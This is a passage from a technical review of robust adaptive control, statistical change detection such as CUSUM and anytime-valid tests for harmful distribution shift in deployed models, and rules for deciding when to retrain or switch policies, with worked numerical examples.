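Hovd and Bitmead reduce the drawback of leakage by applying it only in directions the data are uninformative about. In Anderson's plant under a constant command, this would pull the estimates along the line where they are equal without changing their ratio. In their five-parameter simulation, it stopped the drift without worsening tracking. It does not prevent a burst while a bad initial estimate is still settling, so they suggest adding projection for plants where that is a serious concern.

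Projection confines the estimates to a range that the designer believes contains the true values. If the designer caps q at 10, q still climbs for about 27 hours but then stays at 10, where the loop is stable. The designer has to know a suitable range. A cap of 15 would be useless because the loop fails when q reaches 11.8. Without a disturbance, projection lets the deviation go to zero, which a dead zone typically does not.

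In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) applied projection to Rohrs' plant. Any fixed feedback gain from zero to about 17.0 keeps that plant stable, and they set the limit at 16.7. Under the 16.1-radian command, all the signals stayed bounded with the limit and grew without bound when the researchers removed it. Their proof covers every bounded command. However, calculating the 17.0 requires knowing the dynamics that the model leaves out. Hussain and colleagues also fixed the gain on the command at its ideal value, whereas Rohrs' controller had to adjust both gains. Performance can also be poor even when the signals stay bounded. With a constant command of 10, their loop went into a limit cycle.

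The choice between a dead zone and projection depends on what the designer knows. Sanei and French compare them by the worst peaks in the deviation, the control signal and its rate of change. The dead zone does better when the designer knows a bound on the disturbances but has only a very loose bound on the parameter. Projection does better when the bound on the disturbances is very loose and the uncertainty about the parameter is large enough. In both cases, the advantage grows without limit as the loose bound gets looser. Projection with a very high cap performs badly because the estimate can drift to a high value without visible effect, and a sudden reversal of the disturbance then produces a large, abrupt control move. Sanei and French prove these results for plants with one state and one unknown parameter, and outline extensions to larger plants.

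Tsakalis's objection applies more widely. Modified rules of this kind keep the signals bounded and can keep the average error small, but the error can still have short, recurring bursts. An operator whose product spoils whenever the temperature jumps needs a limit on the peak error.

### Supervision in industrial controllers

Industrial controllers deal with the problem by checking the data before they adapt. Hägglund and Åström (2000), in *Supervision of adaptive control algorithms*, argue that a controller should adapt only when its own control signal caused the variation in the measurement. This test is stricter than checking whether the signals vary enough. For example, the afternoon sun makes the temperature in the heated room vary, but an identifier that learns from this variation will estimate the heat loss incorrectly.

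An excitation detector first establishes whether the control signal is varying enough. Hägglund and Åström then propose further functions that freeze the adaptation in three situations:

- during the first phase of the response to a load disturbance, when the measurement is moving because of the disturbance and the control signal has yet to take effect;
- during saturation, when an actuator has reached its limit and further changes in the control signal do nothing;
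- during oscillations that come from nonlinearities in the loop, such as a sticking valve.

Hägglund and Åström argue that controllers that identify a model need to wait for good data, just as those that follow tuning rules do. They therefore reject some engineers' earlier claim that model-based controllers could adapt continuously, while those that follow tuning rules should adapt only after major disturbances.

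Oscillation is particularly misleading. Hägglund (1992) explains in *Disturbance Supervision in Feedback Loops* that a controller can remove slow disturbances and the plant filters out fast ones. Disturbances in between, near the frequency at which the plant's response lags by half a cycle, get through and may grow. Most adaptive controllers treat the resulting oscillation as a sign that the loop gain is too high, so they reduce the gain. The X-15's gain changer had the same weakness. Hägglund calls such disturbances one of the most common reasons for poor performance in adaptive control.

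People also make this error. Hägglund describes a flow loop in a paper mill that oscillated because friction made the valve stick and then jump. Operators commonly blame such oscillations on bad tuning and weaken the controller, but he shows that this only slows the oscillation. After he retuned the loop, the flow followed nearly a square wave and the control signal nearly a triangular one, a pattern characteristic of friction, so the remedy was to repair the valve.

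His detector adds up the absolute control error between successive zero crossings. Good control gives small errors and frequent crossings, so the total stays low. The alarm limit is 2a/ω, where a is the largest acceptable amplitude, typically 0.5 per cent, and ω is the frequency at which the plant lags by half a cycle. For the paper-mill loop, where that frequency corresponds to a period of about 3.5 seconds, the limit is 0.56 per cent-seconds. An oscillation of 1 per cent with a period of 12 seconds would give a total of 3.8 per cent-seconds and trip the alarm. If nobody has measured ω, the detector can estimate it from the controller's existing settings, so the operator has nothing to tune. A lower limit would catch smaller disturbances but cause more false alarms.

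### A second model as supervisor

A fixed dead zone requires somebody to know the size of the disturbances in advance. Dozal-Mejorada, Thakker and Ydstie (2007), in *Supervised Adaptive Predictive Control Using Dual Models*, replace it with a threshold that adjusts itself. Two models of the plant run side by side. The supervisor model learns continuously but never steers, while the control model steers but updates only when

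(control model's error)² ≥ ε × (supervisor's error)²,

where the designer chooses ε. If the model that is always learning cannot predict the plant appreciably better, the new data probably contain nothing that the control model needs. With ε at 1.5, for instance, a disturbance that gives both models an error of 2 degrees causes no update, since 4 is less than 6. Errors of 2 degrees for the control model and 1 for the supervisor do cause one.

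They tested the design on a pilot-plant heat exchanger, varying the flow of hot water to create disturbances. An ordinary adaptive controller burst after about 1,100 seconds and again after about 2,600. The supervised controller ran for 3,000 seconds without a burst. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the test compared single 50-minute runs at different temperatures, and drift can take days to cause problems. The design also still uses the older modifications, with projection in both models and leakage in the supervisor. In a simulated chemical reactor, the supervisor's estimates burst while the control model's stayed much steadier.

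## How to tell a real change from chance

Measurements vary by chance even when they are informative, so a designer has to decide how much variation should count as a change. Suppose an automated system takes thousands of actions a day and a filter flags 1 in every 1,000 of them for review. One day the rate rises to 3 per 1,000. An operator could count the flags in each block of 1,000 actions and sound an alarm at three or more. But if flags occur independently, about 8 per cent of blocks contain three or more while the rate is still normal. Raising the limit to six cuts false alarms to about one per 1.7 million actions, but it also delays detection. At the tripled rate, only 8 per cent of blocks reach six flags, so the alarm comes on average about 12,000 actions after the change.

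### The CUSUM test

Counting in blocks wastes information, because each new block starts from nothing. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test that carries the evidence forward, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test. For each observation x it computes a log-likelihood ratio,

Z = log(probability of x after the change ÷ probability of x before it).

A flag gives log(0.003/0.001) = 1.10, and an unflagged action gives log(0.997/0.999) = −0.0020, so one flag outweighs nearly 550 unflagged actions. The test keeps a running total W, which starts at zero:

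W(new) = max(0, W(old) + Z), with an alarm when W reaches the threshold h.

Z averages −0.0009 per action at the normal rate, where W stays near zero, and +0.0013 at the tripled rate, where W climbs. The average at the tripled rate is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written I, and it measures how much evidence of the change an observation provides on average.

The reset at zero keeps a long good record from hiding a later change. Without it, a million normal actions would bring the total down to about −900, and the system would have to misbehave for nearly 700,000 actions to bring the total back to zero.

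Page devised the test heuristically. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, gave it a theoretical basis. He considered all tests whose mean run before a false alarm is at least γ observations, and looked for the one with the shortest delay in the worst case, whenever the change comes and whatever the data before it looked like. CUSUM with h = log γ meets the false-alarm requirement, and its worst-case delay is approximately

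delay ≈ log γ / I = h / I.

No test can improve on this as γ grows. In 1986, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ (recounted in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025).

With h = 11.5, the mean run between false alarms is at least e^11.5, or about 100,000 actions. The detection delay is 11.5/0.0013, or about 8,900 actions. In that time the filter raises about 27 flags instead of the usual 9.

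### What a lower threshold does

Lowering the threshold h shortens both the guaranteed run and the delay, but the guaranteed run depends exponentially on h, while the delay is only proportional to it.

| Threshold h | Guaranteed mean run between false alarms | Actual mean run, if flags are independent | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 100,000 actions | 160 million | 8,900 |
| 6.9 | 1,000 | 1.6 million | 5,300 |
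| 4.2 | 67 | 100,000 | 3,200 |

Lorden's guarantee has to hold for every pair of distributions, and it is very loose for rare events like these flags. A designer who wanted 100,000 actions between false alarms and set h from the guarantee alone would take nearly three times as long as necessary to detect a change. Calculating or simulating the actual run between false alarms is better. In the middle row, CUSUM also gives about as few false alarms as counting in blocks with a limit of six, with less than half the delay.

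Making false alarms ten times rarer adds log 10 / I to the delay, about 1,800 actions in this example. The added delay is longer when the change is slight, because each observation is then less informative. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) plots a noisy signal whose mean rises after 500 samples by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the rise 60 samples later, though the average delay at that threshold is more than 200 samples. With a threshold of 1, it gives a false alarm at sample 112.

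### Why repeated significance tests mislead

Operators often repeat an ordinary significance test as data come in. A test at the 5 per cent level limits false alarms to 5 per cent only if the operator runs it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Testing ten times at equal intervals, each time at the 5 per cent level, raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19 per cent, and testing forever makes a false alarm certain.

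*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) shows this effect on simulated yes-or-no data, using a standard lower confidence bound with a 10 per cent error rate. The bound kept to that rate when it was checked once, but soon exceeded it when it was recomputed as observations arrived. One repair is to divide the permitted error among the checks. However, if each check's share is inversely proportional to the square of its number, the hundredth check gets only 0.0006 per cent, and the test becomes slow to detect anything. Dividing the error this way also doesn't account for successive checks sharing most of their data.

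Some popular drift detectors have a related weakness. According to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm within one window of data, but the number of windows grows without bound as the stream continues. The older DDM relies on heuristic thresholds.

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm limit however often the operator checks the results. One way to build one is to bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a notional stake of 1, then multiplies it by 3 at every flagged action and by about 0.998 at every unflagged one. If the true flag rate is still 1 per 1,000, these bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × 0.998 ≈ 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. If the rate hasn't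 changed, an alarm set to go off at 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever doing so, even if monitoring never stops.

The logarithm of this stake is the CUSUM total without the resets. CUSUM in effect places a new bet at every action and raises an alarm when any bet has grown by a factor of e^h. Each bet has at most an e^(−h) chance of ever causing a false alarm, and Lorden proved that the mean number of actions before a false alarm is then at least e^h.

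CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, but not often. The single bet will probably never give one, but it can be very slow to detect a change after a long normal period, for the same reason as a CUSUM without resets. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, analyse this delay for a more flexible method. A confidence sequence is a series of ranges that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value at all times. Their simplest detector raises an alarm when a new range fails to overlap an earlier one. Its delay grows with the length of the normal period, in proportion at first and later roughly as the square root. Their main detector also builds ranges backwards from the latest observation and compares them with the forward ones. It gives occasional false alarms, with a mean run of at least 1/(2α) before one occurs when each sequence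 has error probability α, but its expected delay is bounded. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) observes that shifts rarely come at the start of deployment, so a monitor meant to run for years usually needs a similar trade-off, with some false alarms allowed in order to limit the delay.

### Harmful and benign shift

All these tests detect changes in whatever quantity the operator monitors, and many changes are harmless. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits may still read them correctly when the paper changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should test whether the model's average loss has risen beyond a tolerance, rather than whether its inputs have changed. The loss can be the error rate or any other bounded measure of bad performance.

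Their monitor raises an alarm when

L(t) > U + ε,

where U is an upper confidence bound on the average loss before deployment, L(t) is an anytime-valid lower bound on the average loss since deployment, and ε is the tolerance. If U has a 5 per cent chance of being too low and the whole sequence L(t) has a 5 per cent chance of ever being too high, a harmless shift has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever causing an alarm. In one simulation, 1,000 held-out cases put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error, and Podkopaev and Ramdas set ε at 5 points. The error rate therefore had to rise by about 7.5 points before an alarm became likely.

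They tested the monitor on a small neural network trained on clean images of digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They fed it digits they had blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. Only the sideways shift consistently harmed the network, though to a person it is perhaps the mildest of the three changes. In a second experiment they added three densities of fog to photographs, and only the densest consistently did enough damage to count as harmful. A person judging by appearance, or a test that measures how much the images had changed, could easily have ranked these changes wrongly.

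A test for any departure from the earlier data can fail to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, even when it uses the correct answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried one such test on two slow drifts in the mix of categories. One drift left accuracy almost unchanged and the other seriously reduced it, but the test behaved similarly on both. It consistently detected only sharp drifts. It could not detect a harmful mix that was present from the start, because it had no earlier data to compare it with. Podkopaev and Ramdas advocate the rival method and tried only one simple version of the test, but any test that looks only for change has this last limitation.

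Testing the loss has its own weakness. Because L(t) is based on the average loss since deployment, a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose a model errs on 10 per cent of cases, its error rate jumps to 30 per cent, and the alarm level is 17.5 per cent. If the jump comes after 900 cases, the average reaches the alarm level 540 cases later. If it comes after 9,000 cases, the delay is 5,400 cases. Allowing for chance makes both delays longer. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that an operator can instead start a new test at each time step, as CUSUM does. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with one on the mean run length before a false alarm.

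### Monitoring with few labels or none

Measuring the loss requires knowing the right answers. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only years after the model approved the loan, and expert reviewers are expensive. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors. They use labelled data from before deployment to choose a cut-off on the predicted error that separates bad cases from good ones, then monitor the share of new cases above it.

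The second model can be fairly inaccurate because it only has to rank cases roughly. In their tests on tables of house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health data, it explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in the errors. Even so, when they introduced artificial shifts into the same data, the monitor detected 83 per cent of the harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. When they put the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, that test detected 67 per cent of the harmful shifts, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false.

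Natural shifts were harder to detect. For each US state, Amoukou and colleagues trained a classifier of personal income on census data from 2014, then ran it on data from the other states over five years. They counted any rise in error as harmful. The monitor caught 48 per cent of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9 per cent of its alarms were false. The simpler substitution caught 1 per cent. An alarm from this monitor was therefore good evidence of harm, but the lack of an alarm was only weak evidence that the classifier was safe.

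Its false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the share of cases the second model wrongly rates as bad does not rise after deployment. Nobody can check this without labels. An influx of unusual but easy cases could break the assumption, though Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings.

A few labels remove the need for the assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model supply provisional labels for most cases and use a small number of true labels to correct them:

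estimated loss = loss on unlabelled cases by provisional labels + (true loss on labelled cases − loss on labelled cases by provisional labels).

Suppose the provisional labels imply an error rate of 8 per cent on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases they imply 6 per cent, but the true rate is 10 per cent. The corrected estimate is 8 + (10 − 6) = 12 per cent. This estimate is right on average even if the provisional labels are bad, but bad labels make it noisier. Zhang and colleagues therefore also adjust the weight on the provisional labels, using only past data so that the guarantee still holds.

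At each time step they gave the monitor one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In an image task with slowly increasing noise, the average loss passed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760 and Podkopaev and Ramdas's at about step 800, while a monitor without any labels raised none during the experiment. They also monitored a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions, and gave it harder questions from step 200. The loss passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the provisional labels and 530 without them. The alarm came earlier with a better labelling model, at step 509 on average with the weakest one they tried and step 450 with GPT-4.1.

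The gain was useful but modest, because most of the delay remained. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm in these comparisons. An operator who wanted a smaller chance would have to wait longer or collect more labels.

### What breaks the guarantees

CUSUM has to be designed for a change of a particular size, chosen in advance. The test in the flag example is designed for a tripling of the rate. If the rate rises only to 1.5 per 1,000, the total still drifts downwards on average, because it drifts upwards only when the rate exceeds about 1.8 per 1,000. With h = 11.5, the alarm then takes about 450,000 actions, compared with 8,900 when the rate triples. A change larger than the test was designed for is less of a problem. At 10 flags per 1,000, the delay is about 1,300 actions, compared with 820 for a test designed for that rate.

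Xie and colleagues describe two remedies. One uses the size of change that best fits the data so far, and the other averages the likelihood over many possible sizes. Both generally require more computation, because the previous total is no longer enough to calculate the next one. If there are only a few possible sizes, an operator can run one CUSUM for each. Running three could triple the number of false alarms, but raising the threshold h by log 3, or about 1.1, restores the original guarantee. When the rate triples, this adds about 850 actions to the detection delay.

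With text or images, even the direction of the change may be unknown. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) presents a betting monitor that updates its estimate of the direction as observations arrive. On three real datasets, including one from software that drafts clinical notes, such monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. They estimate normal behaviour from a calibration sample. A sample of thirty cases was enough in the experiments, but the proof holds only in the limit of large samples.

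An uncertain baseline is a problem for CUSUM too. If the operator estimated the normal rate from 10 flags in 10,000 actions, the true rate could easily be 1.5 per 1,000. The mean run between false alarms would then be about 450,000 actions instead of 160 million. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, reverses the usual problem by fixing the acceptable delay at a given post-change distribution and minimising the frequency of false alarms. This suits a designer who has a better idea of what rate would be dangerous than of what rate is normal. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for an uncertain baseline through the upper bound U, which raises the alarm level.

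Dependence between observations can do more damage. Suppose the flags still average 1 per 1,000 actions but come in bursts of five, because one user keeps repeating a request. Each burst adds 5.5 to the total, and three bursts within about 2,500 actions set off the alarm. The mean run before a false alarm falls from 160 million actions to about 63,000, below the guaranteed 100,000. The operator could count bursts instead of flags. In 1998 the statistician Tze Leung Lai extended the optimality results to dependent data under certain regularity conditions, as Tartakovsky and colleagues explain. His version uses the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones, so the designer needs a model of the dependence. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor allows the distribution to drift after deployment, but it still assumes that the cases are independent.

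Finally, the monitored quantity may be a poor proxy for harm. If engineers make the filter stricter, flags can triple while the system's behaviour stays the same. If the system starts doing a kind of harm the filter can't recognise, the flag rate stays at 1 per 1,000, and no threshold on that rate will detect the change. True labels can reveal both problems, but only if reviewers choose cases at random from everything the system does. The correction Zhang and colleagues apply assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. Reviewers who label only flagged actions can find out how many flags are mistaken, but they learn nothing about the harm the filter misses.

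## How often to update when each update has a cost

A drift alarm can show that a model has become less accurate, but the operator still has to decide whether an update is worth its price. Someone must collect data, retrain the model, test it and deploy it, and the new version may have faults of its own. In the simplest case, each update costs A, and the daily loss from staleness is zero just after an update and grows by c every day. An operator who updates every n days then pays a daily average of

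A/n + c·n/2,

where A/n is the cost of updating and c·n/2 the cost of staleness. The total is smallest when

n = √(2A/c).

If A is 1,000 and c is 5, the best interval is 20 days, and the total cost is 100 a day. The exact interval matters little, since updating every 10 days or every 40 costs 125 a day. Because of the square root, the best interval halves only when drift becomes four times as fast. Each day of delay between deciding to update and receiving the new model adds c to the daily cost of every schedule, so the best interval stays the same.

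A fixed update schedule is reasonable if drift is steady, but wasteful if drift comes in jumps. Suppose each update costs 1,000, and a model stays accurate for about 100 days at a time until some event raises the daily loss by 500. The daily loss still grows by an average of 5 a day, so the best fixed schedule is still an update every 20 days, which costs 100 a day. But about four in five of those updates replace a model that was still good, and after a jump the operator waits 10 days on average, losing 5,000. Updating two days after each jump would cost 1,000 for the update and 1,000 for the two bad days, or 20 a day when averaged over the 100 days. Updating on a drift alarm therefore beats the fixed schedule if the alarm comes within 18 days of the jump, leaving aside false alarms, which cost 1,000 each.

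### Waiting until the information doubles

A policy can also become outdated in an environment that never changes, because the agent has learned more since deploying it. In reinforcement learning, the switching cost is the number of times an agent changes its deployed policy. Zhao, He and Gu (2023), in *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a recommendation system that gathers an enormous amount of data every minute but may need several weeks to deploy a new policy. In medicine, experts have to approve each change.

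The researchers have the agent change its policy only when it has about twice as much information as it had at the last change. If the agent is estimating a single average from 1,000 observations, one more barely changes the estimate, so it waits until it has 2,000. Over a million observations, it changes its policy only about 20 times. When the agent is estimating several unknowns, it can use the determinant of its data matrix to measure its information about all of them together.

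Take a linear bandit, an agent that chooses one action per round. A list x of d numbers, with length at most 1, describes each action. The average reward is θ·x, and the agent has to learn θ. Its data matrix is

V = I + the sum of x·xᵀ over all past rounds.

Adding the identity matrix I (unit regularisation) makes V invertible before there are any data. Each eigenvalue of V measures how much the agent has learned in one direction, and the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. Repeating one action raises only one eigenvalue, so the determinant grows faster when the actions excite every direction.

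The agent updates its policy when det V reaches twice its value at the last update. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári introduced this rule for linear bandits in 2011, and Qiao, Yin and Wang (2023), in *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs*, extended it to a wider class of problems. The maximum number of updates, N, follows in four steps:

1. The determinant starts at 1 and at least doubles with each update, so after N updates it is at least 2^N.
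2. The eigenvalues add up to d at the start, and each round adds at most 1 to their sum. By round K, the sum is at most d + K − 1.
3. The product of d positive numbers with a given sum is largest when they are all equal, so det V is at most (1 + (K − 1)/d)^d.
4. Therefore 2^N ≤ (1 + (K − 1)/d)^d, which gives N ≤ d · log₂(1 + (K − 1)/d).

With 10 dimensions and a million rounds, the limit is 10 × log₂(100,001), or about 166 updates. Running the agent for ten million rounds would raise the limit by about 33.

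The agent loses little by waiting. Its squared uncertainty about the reward of an action x is proportional to xᵀV⁻¹x. The determinant of V has not yet doubled since the last update, so this quantity is at most twice as large with the data from that update as with all the data to date. The agent's error bars are then at most √2, or about 1.4, times as wide as they would be with all the data, and the bound on its regret grows by no more than that factor. With or without the rule, the regret is of order d√K, apart from logarithmic factors.

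For tasks with H steps per episode, the agent keeps one matrix for each step and updates when the determinant of any matrix doubles, so the limit on updates is H times as large. *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly different test, updating when the information in any one direction has doubled. Its algorithm has the same regret bound as an earlier one that changed its policy after every episode. Zhao and colleagues extend the approach to nonlinear models.

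All these guarantees assume that the agent's model can represent the task. If it can't, Qiao and colleagues' regret bound gains a term proportional to K, which eventually dominates the √K term. In that case, more data cannot remove the error, however well the agent times its updates.

### How few switches are possible

An agent cannot rule out an option it has never tried, and if its policies are deterministic, it must switch policies to try a different option. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022) use this in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* to prove lower bounds on the number of switches for tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the total number of steps T needs at least on the order of HSA switches. To keep regret growing only as √T, it needs at least on the order of HSA · log log T.

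They also present an algorithm that reaches this minimum with stage lengths fixed in advance. For a million episodes, the stages last about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 579,000 episodes. At T = 100,000, log T is 11.5 and log log T is 2.4, so this algorithm might need about a fifth as many switches as one based on doubling. But its regret bound is H√S times that of the best earlier algorithm they list, a factor of 100 for a task with H = 10 steps and S = 100 states. The actual difference in regret may be smaller, since these are upper bounds.

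The doubling rule is harder to improve on when the agent cannot predict which actions will be available. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) proves that if an adversary chooses the available actions in each round, a linear bandit needs roughly d · log T / log(d · log T) switches to keep its regret near √T. If the available actions come at random from a fixed distribution, about log log T batches are enough.

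Low switching costs also depend on the rewards staying the same on average. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) considers an agent that incurs a cost of one unit for every switch and may face any sequence of losses. In the worst case, its regret and switching costs together grow at least as fast as (T/log T)^(2/3), which eventually far exceeds √T. The agent has to keep returning to previously bad options in case they have improved.

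### Doubling against a calendar

In a simulation, *Rarely-switching linear bandits* (2019) compared a fixed schedule of policy changes with rules that change the policy according to the agent's current uncertainty. The fixed schedule had higher regret, even though it made more policy changes.

The results were different with neural networks. *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic comparison of switching rules on standard deep-learning tasks. The tasks were a simulator of sepsis treatment, 56 Atari games and six simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine. In each test, one policy kept learning while a frozen copy acted, and the switching rule determined when to replace the copy.

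Each rule's score on a task was the natural logarithm of the factor by which the rule reduced the number of switches. A rule scored zero on any task where its reward was more than 20 per cent below that of an agent that updated constantly. The table shows the average scores.

| The rule replaces the acting policy when | Sepsis | Atari | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two networks' internal features differ enough | 9.63 | 3.61 | 8.20 |
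| 1,000 steps have passed | 6.91 | 3.15 | 6.91 |
| the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix has doubled | 8.88 | 2.11 | 4.83 |
| the two policies' actions differ enough | 4.16 | 2.82 | 3.45 |
| the number of visits to some state and action reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 0.00 | 1.81 | 1.92 |

The score of 6.91 is the natural logarithm of 1,000, so the fixed schedule made a thousandth as many switches as the unconstrained agent on the sepsis and MuJoCo tasks without losing too much reward on any of them. It beat both information-doubling rules on Atari and MuJoCo. On the sepsis task, the visit-counting rule switched almost as often as the unconstrained agent, probably because nearly every patient state was new and a first visit triggers a switch.

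The benchmark is a poor test of the theorems. Xu and colleagues had to compress the states with a random projection, and they replaced the determinant with the smallest eigenvalue because their estimates of the determinant were inaccurate. The theorems also assume that the model fits the task, which no one can guarantee for a neural network learning from game images. The benchmark does show that engineers cannot rely on the doubling rule to outperform a fixed schedule when those assumptions fail.

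The comparison also favored the winning rule, because Xu and colleagues chose its threshold by a search that checked the final reward but used the 1,000-step interval without fine-tuning. The sepsis results are weak evidence about reward, since even random treatment scored about 13 out of a possible 15.

### A price or a budget for retraining

For a deployed model whose data are drifting, the amount of new information is only part of the problem. The operator also needs to know how much accuracy a new model would gain and how long the gain would last. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, try to forecast both. They define the cost over a planning horizon as

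total cost = α × number of retrains + the sum of the error rates in all periods,

where α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong.

Their method fits a simple regression to the record of earlier models. It uses the dates on which engineers trained and tested each model, the gap between those dates, and a measure of how the data had shifted. From this it forecasts a probability distribution for the error rate of the current model, and of models that do not exist yet, in each later period. It retrains if

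95th percentile of total cost with retraining < 95th percentile of total cost without it.

Suppose that keeping the old model would cost 2.4 on average and 2.9 at the 95th percentile, while retraining would cost 2.5 and 2.8. The method retrains because this lowers the cost in a bad case, even though the average cost is slightly higher.

Regol and colleagues tested it on five real datasets and two synthetic ones, over a range of retraining costs. It had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven, while CARA, an earlier cost-aware method, did slightly better on flight delays. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from less than 0.1 per cent on fake-review detection to 18 per cent on wildlife photographs, where they ran only three trials.

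On electricity price data from New South Wales, the forecasting method retrained an average of 2.5 times per run when the retraining cost α was 0.1, and 0.1 times when α was 0.9. The drift detector ADWIN, at its stricter setting, retrained once per run on average at either cost, because it does not take cost into account.

| Method | Total cost at α = 0.1 | Total cost at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 2.47 | 3.27 |
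| CARA | 2.73 | 2.78 |
| Forecasting method | 2.24 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 1.93 | 2.68 |

At the high retraining cost, the best schedule was never to retrain, and the forecasting method came very close to it. At the low cost, the best schedule included 5.6 retrainings on average, more than twice as many as the forecasting method used.

Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule over T periods includes at most T − √(α/L) retrains, a limit that an operator can calculate beforehand. Here L is the most that one further period of training data can change the error rate. With α = 0.9, L = 0.01 and T = 10, the limit is 0.5, so the best schedule never retrains. The limit is loose over long horizons. For T = 100 it allows 90 retrains, whereas the square-root formula gives one about every 13 periods.

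Some operators have a fixed budget of updates and no agreed price. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, present a rule for this case that uses only the record of the model's loss. At each step, the rule computes a score from the level and the trend of the loss:

score = P × (current loss − lowest loss so far) + D × (current loss − previous loss).

The constants P and D are for the operator to tune. Control engineers will recognise the proportional and derivative terms of a standard feedback controller. A running debt keeps track of the budget:

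new debt = max(0, old debt + cost of any update − allowance per step).

The model updates when the score times another tunable weight exceeds a threshold that rises with the debt. If an update costs 1 and the allowance is 0.1 per step, the threshold is the debt plus 0.4.

Suppose all the weights are 1, there is no debt, and the loss jumps from a steady 0.5 to 0.9. The score is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the model updates, the debt rises to 0.9 and the threshold rises to 1.3. If the loss stays at 0.9, the score falls to 0.4 and the model waits. If the loss then jumps to 1.6, the score is 1.1 + 0.7 = 1.8, and the model updates again immediately by using part of its later update budget, which a fixed schedule with the same total budget could not do.

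Piaseczny and colleagues tested the rule on image and text data with several drift patterns, allowing updates on an average of 10 per cent of steps. On one set of images, when new kinds of picture arrived in random spikes, the rule averaged 73.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.8 per cent for updating at random times and 55.3 per cent for updating on a fixed schedule. When the new pictures arrived slowly, the rule scored 72.0 per cent, but a simpler rule scored 71.7 per cent by updating whenever the loss rose above its recent maximum, if the limit on updates allowed. On a set of digits, the rule beat the next-best method by 74.3 to 68.1 per cent under spikes and by 74.6 to 73.3 per cent under slow change. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the evidence for the rule is much stronger under sudden drift than under slow drift.

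The proof that average update cost approaches the allowance assumes that the agent knows exactly how much each update will help. The score only roughly approximates this, because exact knowledge would require future data. The score also compares the current loss with the lowest ever recorded, so if the task becomes permanently harder, the score stays high and the agent uses its allowance on updates that cannot help.

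### Comparing the deployed model with one that keeps learning

A more direct way to measure staleness is to run a shadow model that learns from all the new data but makes no decisions, much like the supervisor model in the heat-exchanger experiment. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) applies this idea to Bayesian models, which hold a probability distribution over their parameters. The "learning debt" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shadow model's distribution and that of the frozen, deployed model.

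This debt grows even if the world stays the same, because the shadow model keeps getting more precise. Katz therefore takes the square root of the divergence, subtracts its average value for a deployed model of the same age under stable conditions, and divides by the standard deviation. His most successful rule is to retrain when the result exceeds a threshold tuned for low total cost.

He tested it in a simulation with 200 periods per run and 72 combinations of drift type, drift frequency and retraining cost. The method cost less than retraining on a tuned fixed schedule in all 72, by 32 per cent on average. It cost less than a tuned CUSUM test in 58 of them, but by only 2.5 per cent on average. When retraining costs were much lower, it cost less than CUSUM in only 26.

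The calendar may have been a weak baseline. In runs without drift, the tuned calendar retrained about 47 times at a total cost of 2.77, although never retraining would have cost only 0.88. A calendar with a long enough interval should have come close to 0.88. In the same runs, the debt rule retrained 1.4 times at a cost of 0.57, and CUSUM retrained 8.1 times at a cost of 0.55. The comparison with CUSUM is therefore a better measure of what the debt rule adds, and the gain over CUSUM is small.

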